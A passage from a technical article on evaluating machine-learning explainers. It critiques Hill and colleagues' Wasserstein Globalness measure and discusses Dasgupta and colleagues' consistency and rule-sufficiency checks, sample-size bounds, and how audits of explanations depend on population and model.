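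The argument doesn't apply to two of the four explainers that tied on MNIST, because Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, the method that DeepSHAP extends. Explanations can also vary even when the approximation stays the same, as with Integrated Gradients on the linear model discussed earlier.

Some of the variety in an explainer's output may also be redundant. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) generated 500 local surrogates for a model and searched for a small subset that could replace them. On several datasets, five surrogates approximated the model about as well on new inputs as all 500.

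### Six requirements for a measure

Hill and colleagues list six properties that any measure of globalness should have:

1. The score is never negative.
2. A small change in the mix of explanations changes the score only slightly. This makes it reasonable to estimate the score from a sample of inputs.
3. Pooling two groups of explanations gives a score no higher than the weighted average of the groups' scores. This property is called convexity.
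4. The score is zero only when the explanations match a chosen reference distribution, normally an even spread over all possible explanations.
5. An explainer that gives every input the same explanation has the highest possible score.
6. The score stays the same under any transformation that preserves the distances between explanations, and changes under at least one transformation that doesn't.

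The sixth property rules out some obvious candidates, such as the entropy of the mix of explanations across the dataset (not of the weights within one explanation). Suppose one explainer selects feature 1 alone for 75% of inputs and feature 2 alone for the rest. Another selects feature 1 alone for 75% and features 1 and 2 together for the rest. The second explainer's two explanations are more alike, but both explainers have an entropy of 0.56 because entropy depends only on the percentages.

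An f-divergence has the same weakness. It compares each explanation's probability with its probability under the reference distribution, then averages some function of the ratio. Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation are two examples. With an even reference, swapping the probabilities of any two explanations leaves an f-divergence unchanged, however far apart they are. (Hill and colleagues' main text calls this "feature permutation", but reordering the features preserves distances. Their proof is about permuting the explanations.)

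Stretching a whole distribution of continuous scores changes its entropy, but changing the distance between separate clusters does not. Hill and colleagues tested this with one-number explanations clustered around −12 and 3. Taking absolute values moved the first cluster to 12, which reduced the gap from 15 to 9. Their measure rose from 0.43 to 0.60, while entropy stayed at 2.09 and total variation at 0.71.

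### How to compute Wasserstein Globalness

Hill and colleagues' own measure, Wasserstein Globalness, is the cost of turning the explainer's mix of explanations into an even spread. Moving more probability, or moving it further, costs more. The computation has six steps:

1. Run the explainer on a sample of inputs and collect the explanations.
2. For feature attributions, subtract the average explanation from each one, so that shifting all the explanations by the same amount has no effect. Sets of features don't need this step.
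3. Choose a distance between explanations. The default for attributions is ordinary straight-line distance. The default for sets of features is Hamming distance, the number of features that are in one set but not the other.
4. Choose the reference distribution and draw a sample from it. For sets of features, the default gives every subset the same probability. For attributions, it is uniform over a ball whose radius is the length of the longest attribution vector from any candidate explainer.
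5. Find the cheapest way to move the explanations onto the reference distribution.
6. Divide the cost by the cost for an explainer that always returns the same explanation.

Before the last step, the score is

$$G_p = \left(\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(e,u)\sim\pi}\left[d(e,u)^p\right]\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan that pairs explanations $e$ with reference points $u$, and $d$ is the chosen distance. The order $p$ determines how heavily long moves count. At order 1, moving a quarter of the probability by a distance of 2 contributes 0.5. Hill and colleagues' experiments use order 2, which squares the distances, averages them, and takes the square root.

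### An example with two features

An explainer that selects from two features has four possible explanations: neither feature, feature 1, feature 2, or both. The reference distribution gives each a probability of one quarter.

If the explainer always selects feature 1, three quarters of the probability has to move. One quarter goes to "neither" and another to "both", each at a distance of 1, and the last quarter goes to "feature 2", at a distance of 2. At order 1, the sum of probability times distance is $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1$. Any constant explainer gives the same sum, so the other sums need no further division. The table also gives the average Hamming distance between the explanations for two randomly chosen inputs.

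| Explanations | Globalness at order 1 | Average distance between two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Always feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 1 or feature 2, half each | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feature 1 or both features, half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 (75%) or feature 2 (25%) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Feature 1 (75%) or both features (25%) | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| All four subsets equally | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same globalness, although "feature 1" and "both features" are closer together than "feature 1" and "feature 2". In each row, the two explanations start with half of the probability each, and a quarter has to move from each to a neighbouring subset at a distance of 1. Both rows also score the same at order 2, at 0.58. Hill and colleagues write in an appendix about these two distributions that the closer pair "should have higher globalness", but their measure doesn't give that result.

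With a 75/25 split, the measure does depend on distance, and the closer pair scores 0.75 while the more distant pair scores 0.5. The tie in the even case is consistent with the sixth requirement, which is only that some change in distances affects the score. The score doesn't have to rise whenever explanations move closer together.

The average distance does separate the even pairs, but it gives the same value to a half-and-half mix of features 1 and 2 as to an even spread over all four subsets. The two numbers measure different aspects of variety, and reporting both takes little extra work.

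### Opposite explanations can look global

The problem can be worse with feature attributions. Suppose the model has one feature and the attributions lie between −1 and 1, so the reference distribution is uniform over that range. A constant explainer scores 1. An explainer that alternates evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, but if it alternates between −1 and 1, its score is 1 again, at order 1 or order 2. If an explainer said bankruptcy counted strongly against half of the applicants and strongly in favour of the other half, it would score as global as one that treats everyone alike.

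This happens because Wasserstein Globalness measures how far the explanations are from an even spread, and they can be far from it both when they are all in the middle of the range and when they are at opposite ends.

With two features, explanations that alternate between $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ score 1.14 at order 2, above the supposed maximum, which contradicts the fifth requirement. Hill and colleagues' proof of that requirement uses the single explanation furthest from the rest of the space. But centring moves any constant explanation to the middle of the ball, where it is closest to the rest.

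The proof of convexity also has a gap, because it works only at order 1. Suppose an explainer either selects or doesn't select a single feature for each input. In one group of inputs it selects the feature half the time, which scores 0, and in another group of the same size it always selects it, which scores 1. If the score were convex, the pooled score would be at most the average, 0.5. It is 0.5 at order 1 but 0.71 at order 2.

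The measure can still be useful despite these gaps. Opposite attributions at the edge of the ball are an extreme case, and the average distance between explanations would reveal it. But the version used in the experiments is not guaranteed to have the six properties, so a high score alone doesn't show that the explanations are similar.

### The scale of the scores matters

All the candidates share one reference ball, so an explainer that returns small attributions tends to look global. An explainer whose attributions fill the ball evenly scores 0. If another candidate keeps the ball the same size, halving every attribution raises that score to 0.5, and dividing every attribution by 100 raises it to 0.99. Rescaling doesn't change which features rank highest, so inclusion and exclusion AUC stay the same.

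This matters in practice because explainers use different units. Saliency scores are slopes, while Integrated Gradients scores are amounts of output. Smoothing can also make scores smaller, not just more alike, because slopes with opposite signs partly cancel. Hill and colleagues' algorithm doesn't put the explainers on a common scale, but a practitioner can do so, for example by dividing each explainer's attributions by their average length.

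Hill and colleagues suggest another way around the problem, which is to replace each attribution with the order of its features and use the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders. The reference distribution is then uniform over all possible rankings. Rescaling the attributions has no effect, there is no centring step, and an explainer that ranks features the same way for every input always gets the top score. This version suits comparisons between explainers that tie on inclusion or exclusion AUC.

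Globalness scores computed with different balls aren't comparable. When Hill and colleagues increased the radius for a set of SmoothGrad explainers from 0.83 to 1 and then 2, the scores tended to rise, though the explainers' ranking stayed the same.

### What the main experiment found

Hill and colleagues compared globalness with three faithfulness scores: inclusion AUC, exclusion AUC and infidelity. They used five datasets, with a separate model for each.

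| Dataset | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce | Predict divorce from 54 survey answers (170 people) | Small neural network |
| NHANES | Predict type 2 diabetes from 27 features (3,329 patients) | TabNet, a network for tabular data |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Small convolutional network |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort small photographs into ten classes | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet200 | Sort photographs into 200 classes | ResNet-50 |

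The explainers included saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and SAGE. Hill and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad's averaging to saliency, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with the noise level $\sigma$ set to 0.1, 1 and 10. They had scaled the data to a standard deviation of 1, so the noise at the highest setting varied ten times as much as the data.

Globalness increased with $\sigma$ for all three smoothed explainers and came close to 1 at the highest settings. This is expected, because with so much noise the explainer averages over nearly the same wide region for every input.

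The four explainers' close scores on MNIST, where SmoothGrad was the most global, are weaker evidence of a tie than they appear. The standard error of SmoothGrad's inclusion AUC was 0.50 percentage points, five times the gap between the top and bottom scores, and the other three had standard errors of about 0.2. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients would extend about one point either side of the estimate. The data are therefore consistent with a tie, but they don't establish that the true scores are within, say, half a point of each other. A paired comparison on the same images might narrow the interval.

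The standard errors of the four globalness scores were much smaller, at 0.007 or 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. These errors measure how much the scores would change with another sample of images, but not how much the scores depend on the units of the attributions.

More global explainers were more faithful on some datasets and less faithful on others. On the divorce survey, more global explainers such as SAGE generally did better on exclusion AUC and infidelity. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet200, less global explainers did better, including saliency and guided backpropagation with $\sigma = 1$. But saliency and Integrated Gradients without smoothing, which were among the least global, did relatively poorly on those two datasets. Moderate smoothing gave the best results there.

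Some of these differences may be noise, since the standard errors for exclusion AUC were between 2.6 and 4.2 points on the divorce survey and between 2 and 3 on CIFAR-10. The results don't support using globalness as a substitute for a faithfulness score. In a synthetic test where the correct explanation depended on the input, SAGE's single explanation had low accuracy.

Hill and colleagues also checked whether the measure responds to variety they introduced themselves. They grouped explanations of 1,000 images by class and added the classes a group at a time. Globalness generally fell as classes were added, most steeply for explainers that started with low scores, such as saliency and DeepSHAP. SAGE stayed at 1 throughout. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks variety in ordinary use, despite the artificial cases in which it fails.

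### Many features make the score hard to estimate

A practitioner estimates globalness from finite samples of explanations and reference points. Hill and colleagues prove that the expected error shrinks to zero as the samples grow, but their bound includes a term proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the sample size and $d$ is the number of features. Halving that term takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is about 1,000 times as many with 10 features and about 134 million times as many with the 27 features of the diabetes dataset.

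*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) concludes that this curse of dimensionality "seems unavoidable" for Wasserstein distances in general. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), the rate depends on a distribution's intrinsic dimension, not on the number of coordinates used to record it, so convergence is faster when the data vary in only a few ways. Explanations of similar images may well have a low intrinsic dimension, but the reference distribution fills the whole ball, so sampling it is still a problem. The curse doesn't affect the estimate's convergence rate when an explainer has a small, fixed set of distinct explanations.

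Small samples also tend to overstate the distance between two distributions, so an explainer with very varied output can look more global than it is. Using the same sample size for every explainer helps, as does repeating the calculation with half as many inputs to see whether the ranking changes.

Computing time is another obstacle. *Hierarchical Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2022) puts the cost of an exact solution at the order of $n^3 \log n$ for $n$ points, so using ten times as many points takes more than 1,000 times as long. Hill and colleagues use approximations instead. The sliced Wasserstein distance works as follows:

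1. Pick a random direction.
2. Project the explanations and the reference points onto it, so that each becomes a single number.
3. Sort both lists and compare them value by value.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

Sorting is fast, and *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) notes that the sample size needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the dimension in the same way. However, the number of directions must be large compared with the number of features. For distances other than straight-line distance, such as those between rankings, Hill and colleagues suggest using entropic regularization as the approximation instead. It favours transport plans that spread probability more evenly and are easier to compute.

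The sliced distance is faster to compute than the exact distance, but *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that its geometry is different in high dimensions. This difference can reverse a comparison between explainers. For example, an explainer might give a weight of 1 to a single feature out of 100, with each feature chosen equally often. With a ball of radius 1, its exact globalness at order 2 is 1.23, so it looks more global than a constant explainer. With the sliced distance, its score is below 0.2.

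The exact score is high because almost all of a 100-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. A typical reference point is about 1.2 from the nearest of the 100 explanations but only about 1.0 from the centre, where a constant explanation ends up. But when projected onto one direction at a time, the explanations have nearly the same spread as the reference points. The sliced score therefore fits the intended meaning of globalness much better here. Exact and sliced scores aren't comparable, so practitioners should report which one they used.

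The problem remains if the same explainer returns its chosen feature as a set, because its default globalness at order 1 is then 0.98. A random subset contains about 50 of the 100 features, so it is roughly 50 away from any single feature, and choosing a different feature each time hardly changes the average distance. A better reference distribution for an explainer that always selects one feature is uniform over the 100 one-feature sets. The score is then 0, as it should be. The reference distribution should contain only explanations that the candidates could plausibly return.

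### A simple explainer can give complex explanations

Even when globalness works as intended, it can favour an explainer whose individual explanations are harder to read. For example, if the explainer that picks one feature out of 100 ties on faithfulness with another that always returns the same 100 scores, nearly equal in size, globalness favours the second, even though each of its explanations gives the reader 100 scores to interpret instead of one feature.

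| Explainer | Entropy of one explanation (lower is simpler) | Sliced globalness (higher is simpler) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per input, different each time | 0 | Below 0.2 |
| The same 100 scores for every input | About 4.6 | 1 |

Hill and colleagues' rule selects the second explainer, but a loan applicant who sees one explanation would find the first much simpler.

This kind of conflict is likely to be common, because models often behave simply near any one input but not overall. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region rather than everywhere. For example, a bank's model might use income for salaried applicants, turnover for the self-employed and savings for the retired. Each applicant's explanation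 needs only one feature, but an explanation for all of them has to cover all three and when each one matters.

Smoothing can produce the same conflict within one explainer. It makes the explanations more alike, but averaging explanations that highlight different features can also raise the entropy of each smoothed explanation, as combining two explainers did.

Published complexity scores usually measure individual explanations. Saifullah and colleagues, for instance, used effective complexity, entropy and the share of features scoring above a threshold. None of these would change if every document got a different explanation of the same size, so they can't measure globalness.

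Which explainer is simpler depends partly on how many explanations a person has to read. An explainer that names one feature out of 100 needs about 6.6 bits per case. A constant explainer that states 100 scores at 8 bits each needs 800 bits in total, since its explanation never changes. Someone reading one explanation has far less to absorb from the one-feature explainer, but someone reviewing 1,000 cases has to absorb about 6,600 bits from it and only 800 from the constant one. The totals are equal at about 120 cases. These figures ignore how people read, but a practitioner can make the same comparison with reading times. If the two measures favour different explainers, an applicant with one letter and an auditor with a thousand files may reasonably choose differently.

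## Why an explainer with fewer distinct explanations is easier to verify

An auditor with a thousand files may want to check the explanations as well as read them. If a bank explains a denial by "income below 20,000", the auditor can look for other applicants with incomes below 20,000 and see whether the model denied them too. This works only if the explanation covers several of the files, so the auditor has a reason, unrelated to overfitting, to prefer an explainer that gives fewer distinct explanations.

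### What an explanation implies about other inputs

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn the auditor's check into two measures. Consistency is the chance that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Rule sufficiency is the chance that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if the explainer returned something else for that input. For an input $x$ with explanation $e(x)$,

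$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr\left[F(X') = F(x) \mid e(X') = e(x)\right]$$

$$\text{rule sufficiency}(x) = \Pr\left[F(X') = F(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } X'\right]$$

where $X'$ is a random input from the population of interest. Averaging over $x$ gives a score for the whole explainer.

Suppose a model names the habitat in a photograph, and the explanation for one "savannah" prediction is "contains a zebra". Consistency compares that photograph with others that got the same explanation. Rule sufficiency compares it with every photograph that contains a zebra, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

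LIME can fail on consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues use a model that predicts one class when two features have the same sign and the other class when they don't. Its predictions at (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) are opposite, but LIME returns the same explanation for both, a score of 0.44 for the second feature and nothing for the first. SHAP can't fail in this way because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. Rule sufficiency is harder to apply to either method, because a list of feature scores doesn't show which other inputs it covers.

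### When every input has its own explanation

An explainer could return an applicant's entire file as the explanation. If no two files are the same, the explanation applies to no other applicant, so both measures equal 1 by definition. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a sample of inputs can't confirm such a score.

The proof compares two explainers on an infinite set of inputs, split evenly between two predictions. Explainer A gives every input its own explanation. Explainer B pairs each input with one that gets the opposite prediction and gives both the same explanation. A's consistency is 1, and B's is 0.5 because an input drawn at random from a pair has the opposite prediction half the time. But a finite random sample has no chance of containing both members of a pair, so the auditor sees no repeated explanations under either explainer.

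Real populations are finite, but matched pairs are still rare in samples from large ones. With a million inputs, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of containing a matched pair.

### How many inputs the check needs

When explanations do repeat, the auditor can estimate either measure from a random sample:

1. Run the model and the explainer on every input in the sample.
2. For each input, find the other inputs with the same explanation or, for rule sufficiency, the other inputs to which its explanation applies.
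3. Compute the share of those inputs that get the same prediction. If there are none, record 0.
4. Average the results.

Suppose the sample has five loan applicants. Four have the explanation "low income", and the model denied three of them and approved one. Each denied applicant shares the explanation with three others, two of whom the model also denied, so each scores 2/3. The approved applicant scores 0. The fifth applicant's explanation is unique in the sample, which also counts as 0. The average is 0.4.

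The fifth applicant scored zero only because the auditor had nothing to compare. A full score for that applicant would have raised the average to 0.6. Reporting the share of unmatched inputs next to the estimate is therefore useful, because it shows how much of a low score could be due to missing data.

Dasgupta and colleagues bound the estimate's mean squared error by

$$\frac{4}{n} + \left(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\, \exp\left(-(n-1)\,q(\pi)\right)\right)^2$$

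Here $n$ is the sample size, $p(\pi)$ is the probability that an input receives the explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ is the probability that a random input counts as a match for it. For the consistency measure, $p$ and $q$ are equal. The first term accounts for chance variation in the sample and is the same for every explainer. The second comes from unmatched inputs and grows as explanations become rarer.

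They then simplify this into a rule. For an explainer with $k$ distinct explanations, the mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ if

$$n \ge \frac{12k}{\epsilon} \ln\frac{3}{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rule gives a sample size of about 26,000 inputs for 64 explanations and 836,000 for 2,048. That is a lot of data for a weak guarantee, because a mean squared error of 0.1 means a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

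The simplified rule is far looser than the theorem behind it. The sum in the theorem cannot exceed $k/(2.72(n-1))$, however common or rare the individual explanations are. Substituting that limit into the theorem gives a much smaller required sample size.

| Distinct explanations | Typical error | Simplified rule | Theorem used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.32 | 26,000 | 100 |
| 2,048 | 0.32 | 836,000 | 2,400 |
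| 64 | 0.1 | 438,000 | 510 |
| 2,048 | 0.1 | 14 million | 7,700 |

Dasgupta and colleagues' own experiment fits the last column better. They trained decision trees on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and used each tree as both the model and the explainer. Each input's explanation was its path to a leaf, so the true consistency and rule sufficiency were exactly 1. The estimate was accurate after very few inputs when the tree had 64 leaves, but took about 4,300 inputs to reach 0.9 when it had 2,048.

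A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If all 2,048 leaves were equally common, the expected estimate would be the chance that at least one other sampled input reaches the same leaf. This chance passes 0.9 at about 4,700 inputs, or at about 150 inputs with 64 leaves. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of explanations, but a practitioner who relied on the simplified rule would wrongly conclude that most checks are hopeless.

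The number of possible explanations can also overstate how hard an explainer is to verify. An explainer might have 10,000 possible explanations but use five of them for 99% of inputs. In a sample of a few dozen inputs, nearly every input would then have a match, and the rare explanations could change the overall score by at most one percentage point.

### Highlighted words and rounded scores

Dasgupta and colleagues also tested four explainers that highlight words in film reviews, which a linear model classified as positive or negative. Top Coefficient highlights the word with the largest weight in the model, First Word always highlights the first word, and All Words highlights the entire review. The fourth explainer was Anchors. The scores are averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

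| Explainer | Estimated consistency | Estimated rule sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

All Words has a true score of 1 on both measures but an estimated score of 0, as the proof about unique explanations would suggest. First Word's explanations were less varied than Top Coefficient's, but it still scored lower. It probably scored low because it is a bad explainer, not because it had too few matches.

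The paper's numbers make sense if uniqueness is the number of different explanations divided by the number of inputs. The paper instead describes it as the fraction of inputs whose explanation was unique, but that can't be right. An input with a unique explanation counts as 0 when estimating consistency, so if half of Top Coefficient's inputs had unique explanations, its estimated consistency could not exceed 0.5.

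Feature attributions have the same problem as All Words, because two inputs almost never get exactly the same scores. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore tried several ways of coarsening SHAP scores for boosted-tree models. The table gives the estimated consistency on four of their six datasets.

| Dataset | Unrounded | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
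| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Medieval copyists | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Chess | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Since SHAP's true consistency is 1, the first column shows only that the explanations didn't repeat. On Adult, rounding to one decimal reduced the number of distinct explanations from 98% of the number of inputs to 8%. On the chess data, the same rounding left every explanation different. Keeping only the signs reduced the ratio to 2%, so the score of 0.33 there mostly reflects a real weakness. The signs alone don't determine which of 17 classes the model predicts.

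Rounding changes the explanation the auditor is checking. A score of 0.95 for SHAP rounded to one decimal is good evidence about a dashboard that displays one decimal, but it doesn't estimate the score for unrounded SHAP. The best form of rounding also differs between datasets, so a practitioner should choose it on separate inputs, as with SmoothGrad's noise level.

Globalness also doesn't measure exact repetition. A heavily smoothed explainer can have a globalness close to 1 without ever returning the same attribution twice, so an auditor would have to round its scores before looking for matches. Conversely, an explainer that alternates between two opposite attributions is easy to check, whatever its globalness. Ease of verification is therefore a reason to follow Hill and colleagues' rule only where low variety also means that many attributions are identical.

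### Broad rules and small regions

To check rule sufficiency, the auditor needs inputs to which a rule applies, and these can be much more common than inputs that received the rule as their explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with a 38-year-old farm worker from the Adult dataset, whom the model predicts to earn at most $50,000. They ran Anchors twice, once with a low minimum precision and once with a high one.

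| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Education level at most 9 | Education level at most 9, no capital gain, census weight at most 116,736 |
| Test records with this explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
| Test records the rule applies to | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of those, same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Rule sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The longer rule is more accurate but applies to less than a quarter as many people. If the user would ignore a difference of 0.05 in faithfulness, the shorter rule is the better choice because it is easier to check and applies to more people. With a margin of 0.01, the two aren't tied, and the longer rule is the better choice because it is more faithful.

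Both consistency scores are 1.0, but one is based on much more evidence. With 53 matches out of 53, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.945, whereas with 2,364 out of 2,364, it is very unlikely to be below 0.998.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, extend the argument to explanations that never repeat. They define an explanation as a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model in that region. This definition fits Anchors directly, and they argue that it fits LIME and gradient methods implicitly. It doesn't cover SHAP, which has no obvious region.

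Their auditor sees a random sample of inputs with the model's predictions and explanations, and wants to know how many inputs have an explanation that is wrong too often within its own region. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other sampled inputs that fall in its region. If the smallest region contains a fraction $\lambda$ of the population, they prove that the auditor may need roughly $1/\lambda$ inputs or more, ignoring constants and a small correction to the exponent. They also give a method that splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations for the other. It needs about $1/\lambda$ inputs, though the number rises quickly as the auditor demands more precision.

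Suppose an auditor wants to see ten other applicants inside each region. The auditor would need about 1,000 files if each region covers 1% of applicants, and about ten million if each covers one applicant in a million.

With high-dimensional data, an explanation can be accurate only over a very small region in some cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the model predicts one class on the middle sphere and the other class on the inner and outer ones. For any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere that uses a ball as its region, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. They chose the example to be difficult, and a real model may be much smoother, but they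 expect gradient explanations of images to have the same problem.

### A check covers one population and one model

All these scores depend on who is in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the Adult test data into two populations. About 90% of people in the first had incomes of at most $50,000, while the second was almost evenly split. They compared Anchors, rounded SHAP, rounded LIME and an explainer that shows how an input would have to change to get another prediction. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.934) and rounded SHAP in the second (0.885).

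The two scores aren't comparable. If the model's predictions were split the same way as the incomes, an explainer that returned the same explanation for everyone would have a consistency of 0.82 in the first population and 0.5 in the second. The second population was also smaller, which leaves more explanations unmatched. But both problems affect all four explainers, and the top-scoring explainer differed between the populations, so a practitioner can't assume that a ranking from one group of customers will hold for another.

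Other measures of faithfulness also vary between groups. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts Californian house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% by income. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's output in those areas and in the richest tenth, but only 29% in the poorest tenth. An overall average would hide this difference. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that LIME's faithfulness differed between subgroups and that the gaps were larger when it used fewer features. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but did when limited to a few. Two explainers can therefore have the same average faithfulness while the one that uses fewer features is less faithful for a particular group.

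A small group's errors matter more if the group grows. Suppose an explanation is wrong about 2% of all applicants but 30% of the self-employed. If 80% of a lender's new applicants are the same mix of people as before and 20% are additional self-employed people, the error rate rises to 7.6%. Li (2026) proves a general result of this kind in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, but judges explanations against the true relationships in the data, not against a model.

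Retraining the model is another reason to repeat the check. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, a study of fraud detection, Ozechi (2026) found that explanations made for an old model were still partly relevant to its replacement but consistently less faithful than new ones.

The number of explanations matters more when these checks are repeated. A bank with ten branches serving different populations would need about 47,000 inputs to bring every branch's estimate to 0.9 for an explainer like the 2,048-leaf tree, but about 1,500 for one like the 64-leaf tree. It would need as many again after every retraining.

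### Easy checks can have bad results

Having few distinct explanations makes an explainer's faithfulness easier to measure, but that faithfulness may be low. On the chess data, rounding LIME's scores to two decimals left almost every input with the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues could therefore estimate LIME's consistency very accurately, at 0.11.

A perfect consistency score may be worthless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider an explainer that returns the model's prediction. For a loan model, it has two distinct explanations, "the model approved this" and "the model denied this". Its consistency is 1, and a few dozen applicants are enough to check it, but it gives an applicant no new information. An auditor who ranked explainers only by how easily they pass a check would put this one near the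 top.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Formally, the set of models compatible with the explanation must be less able to fit random labels than the set compatible with the prediction alone. They prove that a gradient at one input isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, since the function could take almost any value a short distance away. The gradient can become informative if the developer guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. An auditor can then also test the explanation at other inputs, so a larger neighbourhood can make it both more informative and easier to check, provided that it is correct throughout that neighbourhood.

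The argument is weaker for someone who knows how the explainer works. For example, the consistency of exact SHAP scores follows from the way they add up, so nobody needs a sample to establish it. The argument is also weaker for someone who can run the model. A developer who wants to test a rule that covers one applicant in a million can generate 1,000 applicants who satisfy it and run the model on them, though the result is less reliable the less realistic those applicants are. Checking consistency this way is harder, because the developer has to find inputs that receive the same explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outside auditors of complex models will need more access than a list of predictions and explanations.

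With that access, a developer can also look for an explainer designed to have few explanations. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) choose one small set of features for all inputs, and each input's explanation is its values for those features. Three features with four possible values each give at most 64 explanations, and 11 yes-or-no features give at most 2,048. They score a set by its consistency, the chance that two inputs with the same values for those features get the same prediction. Their algorithm queries the model on inputs it chooses and, with high probability, finds a set that is close to the best of its size. The algorithm is practical only for small sets, and its guarantee assumes that the features are independent, which is false for features such as income and education. Still, finding the best small set separately for each input is much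 harder, and generally intractable for neural networks.

Most faithfulness scores can be computed without matching explanations. Exclusion AUC and infidelity test each explanation by altering the input it explains, so 400 inputs give 400 usable scores even if every explanation is different. When two explainers tie on exclusion AUC, a developer doesn't get a more precise score by choosing the one with fewer distinct explanations. The choice matters to a regulator or a group of applicants who can't query the model and have only the bank's decisions and letters to compare.

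## When the simpler explainer is the wrong choice

An explainer that gives few distinct explanations is easier to check, but it may give so few because it assigns some inputs explanations that don't fit them. This may not show up in an average faithfulness score, or even in a careful test of whether two explainers' scores are tied.

### The model uses different features in different regions

Hill and colleagues ran an experiment in which the most global explainer was clearly a bad choice. Their two-feature dataset, Jagged Boundary, has two equally large clusters of points. Each cluster contains two classes, separated by feature 1 in one cluster and by feature 2 in the other. They trained a neural network on the data and counted an explainer as right about a point if it gave the larger absolute score to the feature that mattered in that cluster. They then made the boundary between the classes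 more and more jagged by copying the labels of some points to their neighbours, and retrained the network each time.

SAGE had low accuracy because it names one feature everywhere, which is right for only half of the points. Integrated Gradients was the most accurate explainer and had minimal globalness, close to that of the correct explanations. Hill and colleagues conclude that explainers are more accurate when their globalness is similar to that of the underlying data.

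This seems to conflict with their own tiebreaker, which favours the more global explainer. They would presumably answer that the tiebreaker applies only when all else is equal, and they also describe full globalness as an upper limit, not a target for every domain. In this experiment, all else wasn't equal. On real data, a faithfulness score would usually show the same gap, because removing the irrelevant feature first leaves many predictions unchanged. Requiring all else to be equal therefore resolves the conflict as long as the score is sensitive to the mistake. If an evaluator always removed both features together, every ranking would get the same score, and the tiebreaker would favour SAGE.

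Choosing an explainer whose globalness matches the data's isn't a workable rule either. Practitioners rarely know the data's globalness, and an explainer that gave the wrong feature for both clusters would match it exactly while being wrong about every point.

The experiment also uses the data to define the correct explanation, because Hill and colleagues were testing whether explainers can uncover patterns in data. As the boundary gets more jagged, the network may start to use both features near it. A faithful explanation of the network could then count as a mistake, even though someone explaining the model would not consider the bumps in that explanation noise.

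One sign of this problem is that the more local explainer's top feature changes in an orderly way, for example from income among salaried applicants to turnover among the self-employed. If it changes between almost identical applicants, the changes may just be noise in the explainer. The practitioner can check by removing each feature in turn within each region and seeing which one changes the predictions. If that feature differs between regions, the global explainer is missing a real difference in the model's behavior.

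### An average can hide a small group

The two clusters in Jagged Boundary are the same size, which makes the mistake easy to detect. Suppose instead that a bank's model uses only income for salaried applicants and only business turnover for the self-employed. It approves half of each group, and it denies any applicant if the evaluator replaces their relevant figure with the reference value. Explainer A returns income for everyone, while explainer B returns the feature the model uses for each group. The evaluator computes exclusion AUC by removing each explainer's top feature and then the other one, leaving employment type unchanged.

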